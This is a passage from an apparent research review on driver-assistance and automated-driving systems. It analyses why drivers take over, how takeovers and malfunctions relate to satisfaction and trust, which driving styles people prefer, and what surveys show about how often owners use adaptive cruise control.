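Only 46 interventions, or 1.5% after normalization, concerned following another vehicle. In most of these, the driver thought the car was too slow to move off in stop-and-go traffic. Drivers intervened 14 times to get closer to the vehicle ahead in moving traffic and once to drop back. This is surprising because most research on personalizing speed control is about following distance.

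The difference may be partly because these drivers spent less time behind other vehicles. A slower vehicle ahead limited the car's speed for only 31% of the driving time, and motorways made up only 14% of the distance. But this cannot explain all of it, because the 46 interventions amount to about 1.6 per hour of following, compared with about 29 per hour of free driving for the other preference interventions.

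The more important explanation may be that drivers could already choose the gap. Schwager let them change the system's distance setting freely and did not count those changes as interventions. Schwager thinks there would probably have been more interventions if the gap had been fixed. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that people don't care about following distance. It may instead mean that a setting the car remembers works well enough that drivers rarely need to intervene. The set speed on straight roads, which the car does not remember, led to the most interventions.

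### What the drivers said about satisfaction

At the end of the week, drivers rated several statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5):

- **Satisfied with the system in general:** one strongly agreed, eight agreed, six were neutral and two disagreed. The average was 3.5.
- **Satisfied with the number of times they had to intervene:** the answers were mixed, with an average of 2.9.
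- **Would be more satisfied if they needed to intervene less:** nine strongly agreed and the other eight agreed.
- **Satisfied with the system outside the situations in which they intervened:** four strongly agreed, nine agreed, three were neutral and one disagreed. The average was 3.9.

Schwager takes the third answer as a sign that reducing interventions is worthwhile. But it is hard to imagine anyone disagreeing with the statement, because it covers all "needed interventions", including braking for red lights, and mentions no drawbacks, such as a car that sometimes behaves unexpectedly because it has learned something wrong. The answers do not show how much satisfaction would rise, or whether drivers would prefer fewer interventions to other improvements, such as smoother braking.

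The fourth answer is more informative. If most people are content when they don't intervene, their interventions cover most of what bothers them, and a system could learn a lot from those interventions. But one driver with a long commute grew tired of intervening so often and eventually accepted how the car drove. Another sometimes found intervening futile because the car kept behaving the same way. For these drivers, fewer interventions would be a sign of resignation, which a manufacturer that monitored only interventions could mistake for success.

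### The correlation between interventions and satisfaction

Schwager and colleagues then checked whether drivers who intervened more often were less satisfied in general. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the 17 drivers rank on the two measures. It is −1 if ordering the drivers from most to fewest interventions also orders them from least to most satisfied, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

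In 2024, Schwager and colleagues found a correlation of −0.60 between satisfaction and all interventions per minute. The correlation was −0.53 for interventions within the operational design domain and −0.32 for those outside it, though the latter was not statistically significant. Commute length, in minutes or kilometres, was almost unrelated to satisfaction.

The 2024 category "within the domain" combines preference interventions with corrections of wrong data. Schwager later separated the two and found −0.59 for preference and almost exactly zero for wrong data. Schwager suggests that drivers forgive interventions in situations the system was never built for, but are annoyed when they have to correct it in situations it should manage. This sounds plausible, but it fits less well with the result for wrong data, since the system should also manage to notice a car ahead.

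With only 17 drivers, all of these figures are very uncertain. A rough 95% confidence interval for a Spearman correlation *r* from *n* people is

tanh( artanh(r) ± 1.96 × √((1 + r²/2) / (n − 3)) )

This uses Fisher's transformation, which makes the uncertainty roughly symmetrical, with a correction by Bonett and Wright that R-bloggers' *CIs for Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* mentions. For all interventions, artanh(−0.60) is about −0.70, and the margin of error is 0.57. The interval therefore runs from −1.27 to −0.13 on the transformed scale, and from −0.85 to −0.13 after converting back. The same calculation for each kind of intervention gives:

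| Interventions per minute | Correlation with satisfaction | p-value | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.60 | 0.011 | −0.85 to −0.13 |
| Within the domain | −0.53 | 0.029 | −0.82 to −0.03 |
| Preference only | −0.59 | 0.012 | −0.85 to −0.11 |
| Wrong input data only | −0.005 | 0.98 | −0.48 to 0.48 |
| Outside the domain | −0.32 | 0.22 | −0.70 to 0.21 |

The intervals overlap widely, so the true correlation could be weak for preference interventions and strong for interventions outside the domain. Only one of the two correlations is significant, but that does not show that they differ.

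Overlapping intervals also do not show whether −0.59 and −0.32 differ, so it is better to test the difference directly. The result depends on how closely the two frequencies are correlated across drivers, which Schwager does not report. The p-value is about 0.4 if they are uncorrelated and about 0.2 if their correlation is 0.5. The study therefore provides little evidence that preference interventions do more harm than those outside the domain. The contrast with wrong data is stronger, with p-values of about 0.09 and 0.02 under the same two assumptions.

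The overall correlation is better supported but still uncertain. Schwager tested it again with 43 drivers in a simulator and found a correlation in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.10 for general satisfaction and 0.06 for satisfaction with the car's speeds).

### Other explanations for the link

The study only observed what drivers did, so even if the correlation is real, it does not show that intervening made people dissatisfied. The link could have several other explanations, and the 2024 paper goes too far in describing interventions as having a "significant negative impact" on satisfaction.

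First, drivers who already dislike the system may take over more often. Making takeovers easier or rarer would then help only if the car's behaviour also improved. This explanation is compatible with using takeovers as feedback, but not with the idea that takeovers themselves do harm.

The route may also affect both. A commute full of roundabouts, villages and changing speed limits gives the system more chances to annoy the driver and the driver more reasons to take over. The checks on duration and distance do not rule this out, because two half-hour commutes can involve very different roads. To separate the driver's effect from the route's, researchers would need several people to drive the same roads.

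A third possibility is that the study's requirement to describe every intervention aloud affected the ratings. Drivers averaged almost 200 interventions in a week, and describing each one took more effort than intervening does in ordinary driving. People who intervened often had a more tedious week and may have rated the system lower for that reason. The requirement may also have discouraged small corrections, which would make the recorded frequency too low. Schwager could have checked for this by having some people drive without recording reasons and comparing their satisfaction and number of interventions.

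The burden may also have affected the reasons. Tesla had this problem in April 2026, when it began requiring a reason after every takeover from Full Self-Driving, its Level 2 system for city streets and highways. Drivers had to choose "Preference", "Discomfort", "Navigation" or "Critical", or record a voice note. Some tapped an option at random to clear the screen, according to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on 'Full Self-Driving'*. The Porsche drivers had volunteered and could use their own words, so their reasons are probably much more reliable. But five of the 22 people with usable car data either gave poor notes or did not follow the instructions, and those five may have been among the drivers who found the system or the task most irritating.

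The satisfaction rating is crude. Drivers rated a single statement once, and 14 of the 17 chose either "agree" or "neutral". The correlation therefore depends heavily on how those two groups differ and on the other three drivers. A questionnaire with several items, such as the one by van der Laan and colleagues, would have spread out the drivers' scores more and been less sensitive to how someone read one sentence.

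It is also unclear how far the results apply to other drivers. People who work on driver assistance know what these systems can and cannot do, so they probably make fewer unnecessary interventions than ordinary customers. They may also notice flaws that others would miss, or rate their employer's product more generously. Their taste for speed may not be typical, and older drivers, who are missing from the sample, might have wanted the car to slow down more often. The finding that preferences are a major reason for intervening seems more likely to hold for other drivers than the exact figure of 53%.

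### Trust and purchase

The study did not measure trust or purchase. A driver who braked before a turn because the car felt too fast may have doubted that it would slow down in time, or may just have found the speed uncomfortable. The label "personal preference" covers both reasons, and the questionnaire had no question about trust that could distinguish them.

The drivers also didn't have to decide whether to pay for the system or switch it on, since Schwager had asked them to use it. The questionnaire's closest measure of uptake was the statement "I would use the driving function privately", but Schwager reports ratings only for the other four statements. The written comments suggest that most of the drivers would use the system on their commutes, mainly outside towns. They had all used such a system before the study, so their comments are weak evidence about people who have tried one and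 given up on it.

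## Experiments on trust, takeovers and preferred driving style

Experiments can test causes that the Porsche commutes left unresolved, because researchers control how the car drives and when it hands back control. Trust tends to dip after a takeover request or a malfunction, and usually recovers if the system then works well. But the system starts these takeovers. None of the experiments below varied voluntary takeovers while keeping the car's driving the same, so it is still unknown whether having to correct a car's style lowers trust. Some evidence suggests that people trust a car more when it drives as they do, but many want it to drive more cautiously than they do.

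### Trust after a takeover request or malfunction

In *The More You Know*, Kraus et al. (2019) measured trust repeatedly during a single simulated drive. Thirty-one people, average age 24, played Tetris on a tablet while a Level 3 car drove and overtook on a motorway by itself. After each overtaking manoeuvre, the researchers paused the simulation and participants rated their trust from 1 to 7. Everyone received one takeover request early in the drive and another at the end. Halfway through, the car malfunctioned for 16 participants, giving a warning, slowing down and stopping at the side of the road.

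A second experiment, with 47 new participants and no takeover requests, tested whether explaining malfunctions in advance protects trust. Before driving, about half learned that reflections, such as those from a large white truck, could confuse the sensors and trigger an emergency stop. They also experienced such a stop in a practice drive. The others learned only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions. The car then malfunctioned for about half of each group.

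The table shows average trust around each event. The figures for all 31 people combine the two groups' published averages.

| Event | People | Before | Just after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First takeover request | 31 | 5.52 | 5.28 | 5.52 |
| Malfunction, first experiment | 16 | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Same point, no malfunction | 15 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 |
| Second takeover request | 31 | 5.86 | 5.47 | 5.27 |
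| Unexplained malfunction, second experiment | 11 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Explained malfunction, second experiment | 12 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust fell by about a quarter of a point after the first takeover request and had recovered by the next rating. Everyone received the request, so there is no comparison group. Participants also gave the lower rating while driving manually, so part of the drop may come from rating a system that was off at the time.

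The malfunction had a larger effect, but the rating straight after it came from a longer questionnaire than the ones before and after. Trust also dipped slightly at that point in the group whose car worked perfectly, and Kraus et al. suggest that the extra questions may have made people more critical. Comparing the size of the dip in the two groups takes care of this problem:

dip = (trust before + trust later) / 2 − trust just after

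Trust dipped by 0.66 points in the group that experienced the malfunction and by 0.19 in the group that didn't. The difference is 0.47, with a rough 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.91 based on the standard errors implied by the published tests. The malfunction probably lowered trust, but the sample is too small to show by how much. By the end of the main drive, trust no longer differed significantly between the two groups.

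After the second takeover request, trust fell further even once the car had resumed driving, and ended 0.59 points below its level before the request. The last rating again came from the longer questionnaire, but this is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because trust dipped by at most 0.22 at the midpoint in groups without a malfunction. The experiment ended too soon to show whether repeated requests do more lasting damage or trust needed more time to recover.

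### Whether explanation helps

The evidence that explaining a malfunction helps preserve trust is suggestive. Trust fell by about 0.45 points after an unexplained malfunction, a significant drop, and by 0.12 points after an explained one, which was not significant. Kraus et al. conclude that information given in advance can prevent the loss of trust. However, the difference between the two drops was 0.33 points, with a rough interval of −0.12 to 0.77 (p ≈ 0.14), so a larger experiment could easily find a smaller effect.

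The people who received the explanation had also experienced a malfunction in practice, and that experience, rather than the explanation, might have protected their trust. The first experiment is some evidence against this, because everyone in it had experienced an unexplained malfunction in practice and trust still dipped when the car malfunctioned later.

Manufacturers may worry that telling customers about a system's weaknesses will put them off. In the second experiment, average trust before the main drive did not differ significantly between people who had heard about the malfunctions (5.19) and those who had not (5.33). With fewer than 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest loss of trust.

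Explanation might work differently for voluntary takeovers, improving trust without reducing interventions much. A driver who knows that the car slows down early because its map shows a sharp bend may stop worrying that it has made a mistake but still find the speed irritating.

### Trust over several days

In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers’ Behaviour*, Large, Burnett and colleagues had 49 people make the same simulated commute on five consecutive days in Nottingham. They drove manually for about five minutes, let a Level 3 system drive on a dual carriageway for about twenty, and drove the rest themselves. A minute before returning control, the car normally alerted them to prepare, and it then gave a ten-second takeover request. On the fourth day, bad weather caused an emergency handover with only the ten-second request and an urgent alarm.

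Average trust was 5.4 out of 7 on the first day and was significantly higher on each of the last three days than on the second. It did not fall after the emergency. Acceptance, measured with a separate questionnaire, was highest on the fifth day. By then these drivers had taken over at least once a day, so the lasting loss of trust after the second request in Ulm does not seem to be a general result of repeated takeovers.

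The study is weaker evidence that the emergency did no harm. Everyone experienced it, so the study had no comparison group to show whether trust would have risen faster without it. Participants also completed the questionnaire after the drive, when a dip like those in Ulm, which lasted only until the next rating, might have passed.

Some participants had a display showing whether the car's sensors were working. With it, they were ready to drive 2.1 seconds sooner in the emergency. The researchers counted drivers as ready once they had looked at the road and put a hand on the wheel. Large and colleagues compared the displays' effects on readiness and mirror checks but not on trust, so it is unclear whether information that helps drivers take over also makes them trust the car more.

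*L3/L4 long-term study about user experiences*, by Metz, Wörle and colleagues, describes three studies from L3Pilot, a European project that tested automated driving on public roads. In each study, people repeatedly used an automated driving system for motorways. One study used a simulator, one was part of the road tests, and one used a "Wizard of Oz" car, in which a person secretly drives while participants believe the car is driving itself. Overall, people got used to the system, gained trust and rated it positively. This suggests that repeated use may build trust, but the average increase does not show how takeovers affected it.

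Trust probably depends on more than the amount of exposure. *Trust in automated driving systems*, a summary of a review from the Technical University of Munich, concludes that the order and perceived quality of people's experiences shape trust, and that duration alone does not. A study that reports only total hours of use may therefore miss the difference between a driver whose first week went smoothly and one who had to brake hard on the first day.

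Higher trust is not always good, either. Drivers in the Nottingham study looked at the road for about a third of the automated driving time on the first day and less than a fifth on the last. Looking away this much would be dangerous with a Level 2 system. Kraus et al. therefore treat calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do, as the goal. If a driver learns about a real limitation from a takeover, a lower trust rating afterwards may be an improvement.

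### What these experiments imply for voluntary takeovers

All of this evidence concerns Level 3 systems that request a takeover or fail. Drivers learn something new from these events about what the system can handle. They learn much less when they speed up on a straight road because the car is driving at exactly the speed limit, since the car is doing what it was built to do.

Voluntary takeovers may affect satisfaction but have little effect on trust. In the first Ulm experiment, people who trusted the car more also considered it more reliable, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.71 at different times. Someone could consider a car completely reliable and still find it too slow. But a driver who often corrects a car may also begin to trust it less, particularly if they cannot tell a cautious setting from an error.

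To test whether takeovers or the driving style itself reduces trust, researchers could give two groups a car with the same driving style and let only one group correct it. Or they could have a hidden operator make the corrections for one group, so that the car's final behaviour is the same for both groups but one does less work. The takeovers would be responsible if trust fell only among people who made the corrections themselves, whereas an equal fall among people who could not intervene would mean the driving style was the cause.

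### Low trust as a cause of takeovers

Trust also affects whether people take over. In the theory that Kraus et al. build on, trust influences when people let a system drive, and their experience with it then changes their trust. Someone who doubts that the car will brake in time, and so always brakes first, never sees whether it would have stopped by itself. Their distrust and their takeovers could therefore both stay high, although the takeovers did not cause the distrust.

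Some researchers measure trust by counting takeovers, which assumes that the two are linked. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2021), one of several that Schwager reviews, people drove through simulated intersections and then experienced a conservative, a moderate and an aggressive automated style. The researchers measured trust by how often people used the pedals, assuming that drivers who do not trust a system commonly intervene. The automated style did not affect the total number of interventions, but people pressed the accelerator more with the conservative style and the brake more with the aggressive one.

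Lee and colleagues counted both accelerating and braking as distrust, but a count of takeovers cannot distinguish a lack of trust from impatience. If drivers accelerated 20 times and braked 5 times in the conservative car, and did the reverse in the aggressive car, each car would have 25 interventions and this measure would show equal trust. But drivers who accelerate probably think the car is too slow, while those who brake may be frightened.

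Even braking may be a poor measure of trust if the driver has no time to think. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, studied how drivers respond when an automated car suggests what to do, such as whether to swerve to avoid a collision. They ran two simulator experiments with 54 participants each, varying the accuracy of the suggestions in one and the time people had to decide in the other. With more than about 3.5 seconds, people made choices close to the best ones, judged by their own ratings of the possible gains and losses. With less time, they tended to choose the cautious action whatever the car suggested. A driver who brakes suddenly may therefore be following a simple rule for emergencies, and might have done the same in a car they trusted.

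### Whether a matching style increases trust

Ma and Zhang (2021) tested the claim about personalization more directly. As Schwager describes the experiment, participants first completed a questionnaire that classified them as aggressive or defensive drivers. Roughly, a defensive driver keeps larger gaps and accelerates and brakes more gently. Each participant then experienced both an aggressive and a defensive automated style in various simulated situations, and could take over at any time. They rated their trust and acceptance of each style in questionnaires.

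People rated the car significantly higher on trust and acceptance when its driving style matched their own, and they took over significantly less often. Schwager does not give the size of these differences, so the results support an effect of matching but don't establish whether it is large enough to matter to a manufacturer.

Ma and Zhang measured trust separately from takeovers, so their experiment avoids the problem with counting pedal presses. They also chose how the car drove, so any differences between a person's two sets of ratings must have come from the car's style, chance or the order of the drives. The results are good evidence that a mismatch leads to takeovers and lowers trust, which are two parts of the adoption argument.

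The takeovers did not necessarily lower trust, because the mismatch between the car's driving style and the driver's preference could have caused both the takeovers and the lower trust. This may not matter much for personalization, since a better match would fix both problems, but it matters for other solutions. If the effort of taking over bothers people, a car that remembers a corrected speed would help even if its style were otherwise unchanged. If the driving itself makes them uneasy, making corrections easier would do little.

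An average advantage for matching also does not mean that each group prefers its own style. Consider these invented trust ratings:

| | Defensive car | Aggressive car |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive drivers | 6 | 3 |
| Aggressive drivers | 5 | 4 |

The matching combinations average (6 + 4) / 2 = 5 and the others average (3 + 5) / 2 = 4, even though both groups trust the defensive car more. A manufacturer with these results should sell everyone the defensive car. To justify offering two styles, it would need evidence that aggressive drivers trust the aggressive car more.

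### Drivers who want a more defensive car

Several experiments suggest that many drivers prefer a car that drives more defensively than they do. Basu and colleagues (2017) recorded people driving in a simulator in a range of situations. On another day, they had the same people experience four recorded styles as if an automated car were driving, without telling them that one was their own. The participants generally preferred a style significantly more defensive than theirs.

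Yusof and colleagues (2016) had participants sit in the back of a Wizard of Oz car as it drove on real roads in an aggressive, a defensive and a very defensive style. A questionnaire had classified the participants as aggressive or defensive drivers, but both groups liked the defensive style best. Both preferred it to the very defensive style, so the result shows that a car can be too cautious even for defensive drivers.

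A simulator study by Peng and colleagues (2024) also used a questionnaire to classify drivers. Everyone found a defensive style more comfortable than an aggressive one, but people considered the style closer to their own more natural.

In the most recent of these experiments, *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026) let people adjust the car. They built on their institute's earlier work on three "semantic" driving styles (defensive, relaxed and sporty), which each combine several technical settings under a word that drivers understand. In the earlier study, most people settled on a stable group of settings and often chose one of the ready-made styles.

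In the new study, 14 people drove a motorway route in a moving simulator with the cabin of a VW Golf. They then let the car drive and used a touchscreen to adjust how it accelerated, followed, overtook and changed lanes until they found its driving comfortable and acceptable. With the settings they chose, the car on average drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, stayed closer to the centre of its lane and left a longer time gap to the vehicle ahead.

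Two of these differences are weak evidence of what people want. A computer can steer and accelerate more steadily than a person regardless of the settings, and the touchscreen had no setting for where the car drove in its lane. Speed and following distance are more informative because people could influence them more directly. Everyone drove manually first, so getting used to the simulator may also have contributed to the differences. Shah and colleagues did not measure trust, but they recommend doing so in future work.

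### Drivers who want a car similar to themselves

Other experiments found preferences closer to people's own driving. Griesche, Dotzauer and Käthner (2016) used almost the same method as Basu and colleagues, but only for overtaking a slower vehicle on a two-lane highway. People generally preferred a style similar to their own. They did not always rate their own recording best, though they rated it positively on average. They tended slightly towards more defensive styles, and everybody disliked very aggressive overtaking.

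De Gelder and colleagues (2016) tested drivers in a real car. Participants first closed the gap to a vehicle ahead themselves, then tried several settings of adaptive cruise control. Most preferred a setting close to their own behaviour, but again tended towards slightly more defensive driving.

Vasile and colleagues (2023) measured how people drove on German motorways, then had them ride in the passenger seat of a Level 3 car that drove defensively. Defensive drivers found it comfortable, and aggressive drivers gave it low ratings. This fits the idea that people like a car that drives as they do, but the researchers tested only one style. The aggressive drivers might have liked a faster car even less, or they might be harder to please in general.

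### The style that people believe is theirs

Basu and colleagues also asked participants how closely each recorded style resembled their own driving. Most people preferred the style they thought was theirs, so they apparently did want a car that drove like them. But that style had little relation to how they had actually driven.

One explanation is that people think they drive more cautiously than they do, so they recognize themselves in a cautious car and like it for that reason. Another is that they decide which car they like first, then assume it drives like them because they think they drive well. Being driven may also feel different enough from driving that people cannot recognize their own style, since a passenger, unlike a driver, does not know when a late-braking car will start to brake.

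Researchers could distinguish between the first two explanations by telling people that a randomly chosen driving style is their own. If people then liked the style more, the belief itself would matter, and a manufacturer could raise satisfaction just by telling customers that their car had learned from them.

People's descriptions of their own driving only roughly match how they drive. In *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior*, 62 German drivers completed a detailed questionnaire about their driving style and then drove an instrumented car, mainly on country roads. Their answers correlated modestly but significantly with their driving, primarily with how strongly and abruptly they accelerated. How they took curves varied a lot from person to person. People may also give answers they think are socially acceptable, which makes self-reports less accurate.

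Ma and Zhang classified drivers by questionnaire, so they matched the car to how people described their own driving. Their participants may have trusted a car that drove the way they believed they drove, as in the study by Basu and colleagues. If so, a system that learned from pedal data could closely match a person's real driving and still not drive in the style that person would trust.

### Why the results differ

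The next table compares the eight experiments that give some indication of preference. "Similar" includes results with a slight tendency towards more defensive driving.

| Experiment | Setting | Situation | Own style measured by | Preferred style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | Simulator | Varied | Driving | More defensive |
| Peng and colleagues | Simulator | Varied | Questionnaire | More defensive |
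| Shah and colleagues | Simulator | Motorway | Driving | More defensive |
| Yusof and colleagues | Road, back seat | Varied | Questionnaire | More defensive |
| Ma and Zhang | Simulator | Varied | Questionnaire | Similar |
| Griesche and colleagues | Simulator | Overtaking | Driving | Similar |
| De Gelder and colleagues | Road, driver's seat | Closing a gap | Driving | Similar |
| Vasile and colleagues | Road, passenger seat | Motorway | Driving | Similar |

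The use of simulators does not explain the split. Three of the five simulator experiments found a preference for more defensive driving, compared with one of the three on real roads, even though people in a simulator could choose faster styles without risking injury in a crash.

Where participants sat does not explain the differing results either, although Schwager notes that seat position can change the experience considerably, and a passenger has no pedals to intervene with. The two experiments with passengers disagree with each other, and the other six are evenly divided.

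Differences in how researchers measured people's own driving style explain the mixed results a little better. Two of the three experiments that used questionnaires found a preference for more defensive driving, compared with two of the five that recorded driving. A poor measure of style would make it harder to detect that people want something like their own. With so few experiments, though, this difference could easily be due to chance.

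The situation is the most promising of the four explanations. Both experiments on a single manoeuvre found that people preferred driving similar to their own, while four of the other six found a preference for more defensive driving. Perhaps people have a definite idea of how to overtake or close a gap, but judge a whole drive more by how safe it feels. But even if the situation made no difference, there would be about a 21% chance that both single-manoeuvre experiments found a preference for similar driving (6 of the 28 possible pairs).

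Differences in the questions researchers asked and the driving styles they offered may matter at least as much. Peng and colleagues got different answers from the same people when they asked about comfort and when they asked about naturalness. If the "aggressive" car is more aggressive than almost anyone's own driving, people will choose the defensive one even if they would prefer their own style. Griesche and colleagues avoided this problem by including a recording of each person's own driving. Basu and colleagues did the same but reached the opposite conclusion.

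### Copying a driver and adapting to a driver

The disagreement is smaller than the table suggests, because people can want a car that is more defensive than they are and still differ in what they want. Take two drivers who go through a certain curve at 70 and 90 km/h when they drive themselves. Their preferences for an automated car might follow any of these patterns:

| Pattern | First driver wants | Second driver wants |
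|---|---|---|
| A copy of their own driving | 70 | 90 |
| Their own driving, but 10 km/h slower | 60 | 80 |
| The same speed for everybody | 65 | 65 |

A simple equation covers all three:

preferred speed = a + b × own speed

Copying a driver's own style is right only if *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. In the second pattern, *a* is −10 and *b* is 1, so copying would make the car too fast, but the two drivers still need different settings. In the third, *b* is 0, so the manufacturer can give everyone the same setting. The objection that people do not want their own style copied therefore rules out personalization only if *b* is close to 0.

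The results of Griesche et al. and De Gelder et al. fit the second pattern best, with a small reduction. Yusof et al. and Peng et al. offered only two or three styles, so their results cannot distinguish the second pattern from the third. Both drivers in the example would choose a car that takes the curve at 70 over one that takes it at 95, although one wants 60 and the other 80.

Shah and colleagues have the right kind of data to estimate *b*, since they let people adjust the car and also recorded their manual driving. They conclude that people's preferences were often inversely related to their own driving, which would make *b* negative, meaning the fastest drivers would want the car to drive the slowest. They base this on cosine similarity, which is positive when a person's manual and automated driving differ from the average in the same direction and negative when they differ in opposite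 directions.

The result depends on which average the researchers used. Suppose two people each want the car to drive 15 km/h slower than they do. One drives at 130 km/h and chooses 115 for the car, and the other drives at 120 and chooses 105. The average of all four speeds is 117.5. Both people drive faster than this and choose a slower speed for the car, so both similarities are negative. With separate averages of 125 for manual driving and 110 for automated driving, the first person is 5 above both and the second is 5 below both, so both similarities are positive.

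Shah and colleagues do not say whether they standardized the two kinds of driving together or separately. If they standardized them together, negative values would be expected when everyone wants a somewhat slower and smoother car, and would not indicate an inverse relationship. Plotting each person's chosen speed against their own driving speed would show whether the relationship is inverse, although 14 people would give only a rough estimate.

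A preference for more defensive driving is also consistent with the Porsche commutes, in which drivers mostly made the car go faster. The second driver in the example might take the curve at 90 but want the car to take it at 80. If the system took it at 70, they would press the accelerator, even though they want the car to drive more slowly than they do. A system trained on their manual driving would take the curve at 90, and they might brake.

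When a driver presses the accelerator because the automated car is going 70, they are reacting to the automated car, so learning from such interventions seems safer. The press reliably shows that 70 is too slow for them. The speed they reach is a less reliable sign of what they would like the car to choose, because while pressing the accelerator they are driving again and may go up to their usual 90.

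## What surveys, interviews and sales figures show about use and purchase

The argument that takeovers slow adoption also depends on satisfaction and trust affecting whether people buy and use these systems. In interviews, some drivers say they switch systems off because of how the car drives. Others leave them off in cities because they would have to take over at every light, which a different driving style would not fix. In surveys, people more often say they don't need or understand a system, or that they worry about malfunctions and cost. The most detailed surveys did not count takeovers, so they cannot show whether people who take over often are more likely to stop using a system.

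### How often owners use the systems they have

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026), a research organisation set up by the motoring association AAA, surveyed 3,466 US drivers online in August and September 2025. Of these, 2,267 had bought a car with some form of driver assistance in the past five years. The table combines new-car and used-car buyers, whose answers were very similar.

| How often owners use it | Adaptive cruise control (1,740 people) | Lane centring (1,245 people) |
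|---|---|---|
| Almost every time they drive | 17% | 23% |
| Most of the time | 23% | 18% |
| Sometimes | 35% | 30% |
| Rarely | 16% | 18% |
| Never | 8% | 11% |

Only 40% of the buyers used adaptive cruise control at least most of the time, but 79% agreed that they could trust it and 88% that it was useful. Many must therefore trust it but leave it off for much of their driving. This may be sensible, since it helps little on streets with frequent traffic lights.

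Non-use looks much more common in a British survey of 1,350 motorists, which the polling company Censuswide ran in summer 2026 for Dick Lovett, a group of car dealerships. According to Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech Meant To Save*, 25.9% of owners whose cars have adaptive cruise control never switch it on, and another 7% wouldn't know how to. Carscoops does not give the wording of the question or the number of respondents whose cars had the feature.

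The American figure is probably too low. Participants had to have recently driven a car that they knew had lane keeping, lane centring or adaptive cruise control. The researchers then removed 254 people who turned out not to be familiar with any of the three. These people were presumably among the least likely to use them. Roads and cars also differ between the two countries, so the gap between 8% and 26% does not show that British drivers like cruise control less.

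How often people use a system is also different from how far they drive with it. For example, a driver might make 200 trips of 10 km in town and 20 trips of 200 km on motorways each year, and use cruise control only on the motorway. They would use it on 9% of their trips but for 67% of their distance. They might answer "rarely" in a survey, although they use the system for most of the driving it was built for. The NHTSA study's figure of about a third for Level 2 control is a share of distance, so it cannot be compared directly with these survey answers.

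### Why drivers switch systems off

Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2025), in *Disuse of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS)*, interviewed 35 American drivers who had used adaptive cruise control and lane keeping together for more than six months. They distinguish disengagement (switching a system off temporarily) from disuse (a lasting choice to avoid it), and suggest that repeated disengagement can turn into disuse. But they did not test this progression, because they interviewed each driver only once and used "disuse" for both behaviors in their analysis.

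The clearest examples of takeovers discouraging use came from city driving. Drivers described braking for a stop sign or a light, switching cruise control back on and having to brake again a block later. They found this more work than driving by hand, and some had stopped using cruise control in town. Because these takeovers are mandatory, a car would help these drivers by recognising lights and stop signs, not by learning how briskly they like to accelerate.

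Other drivers complained about the car's driving style. One thought it took curved off-ramps too fast, another felt sick when it accelerated and braked hard, and a third wanted it to change lanes earlier before an exit. Some found it too hesitant at four-way stops and worried about annoying the people behind them. One driver switched off Tesla's Full Self-Driving so that other people on the road wouldn't mistake its driving style for the driver's own. The Porsche commuters similarly disliked feeling like an obstacle.

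Another driver took over when running late, because the car drives slowly and carefully by default. This person may not want the car to drive faster every day. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite two 2024 studies in which people preferred different driving styles in different situations. If that is common, a system that learned a single style for each driver would prevent only some of these takeovers.

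Many of the other reasons had nothing to do with style. Some people enjoyed driving, felt they didn't need help, or preferred a prettier route to the fastest one. Others did not trust the car near schools and roadworks, where a child or a worker might step into the road. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios summarize a 2024 study by Nordhoff of people using a test version of Full Self-Driving, which also found a mix of reasons, including how drivers perceived the automation and other road users.

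The interviews cannot show which reasons are most common. The researchers chose not to rank the themes by how many people mentioned them, and their questions influenced what came up. For example, they asked about features not working properly and about school zones and construction areas, all of which drivers discussed. The sample also left out anyone who had tried a system for a week and given up. Those people may have objected more strongly to how the car drove, or may have been unable to work the controls.

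### How many people blame the way the car drives

Koster, Koepp and colleagues (2026), in *ADAS*, report a much larger survey of 2,823 people in China, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US who had bought a new car with driver assistance in the past three years. For each feature they did not use very regularly, respondents chose the biggest barrier to use from five options. On average, 38% said they didn't like or need the feature, and 24% said they didn't understand how to operate it. At most about a fifth chose "The feature does not act as I would like it to".

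That option comes close to describing a complaint about driving style, but drivers could also choose it because their lane keeping stops detecting the lane markings. The average covers 13 features, including blind-spot warnings and automatic parking. A driver who finds the car's acceleration unpleasant could instead choose "I don't like/need it", which combines dislike of the system with lack of interest in it. The share of people who avoid cruise control or lane centring because of how it drives could therefore be well above or below a fifth.

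About one in seven of the American car buyers said that adaptive cruise control had at some point not worked as they expected, and the figure for lane centring was similar. These figures probably leave out a lot of irritation about driving style, because a driver who knows that the car will crawl through a certain bend every morning is not surprised when it does.

The researchers considered asking about risk tolerance and speeding in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety survey but left both out, partly to keep it short. The survey therefore does not show whether people who like to drive fast leave these systems off more often. This would have been useful to know, since the Porsche drivers mostly intervened to make the car go faster.

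The idea that driving style causes disuse is repeated more widely than the evidence supports. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) lists driving style as a possible reason people disengage or stop using Level 2 systems. It cites the Delft interviews for this, along with the study by Yang and colleagues, which grouped takeovers by how the car moved and did not ask drivers for their reasons. The AAA Foundation publication also calls for research into "why and when drivers disengage or abandon these systems".

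### False alarms and emergency braking

Many surveys define driver assistance broadly enough to include warnings and emergency braking, so their results provide little evidence about takeovers. In the survey by Koster and colleagues, about 70% of owners regularly used safety features and about 60% regularly used comfort features such as adaptive cruise control. But "using" means different things in the two cases, because a warning typically works until someone turns it off, whereas the driver has to switch cruise control on.

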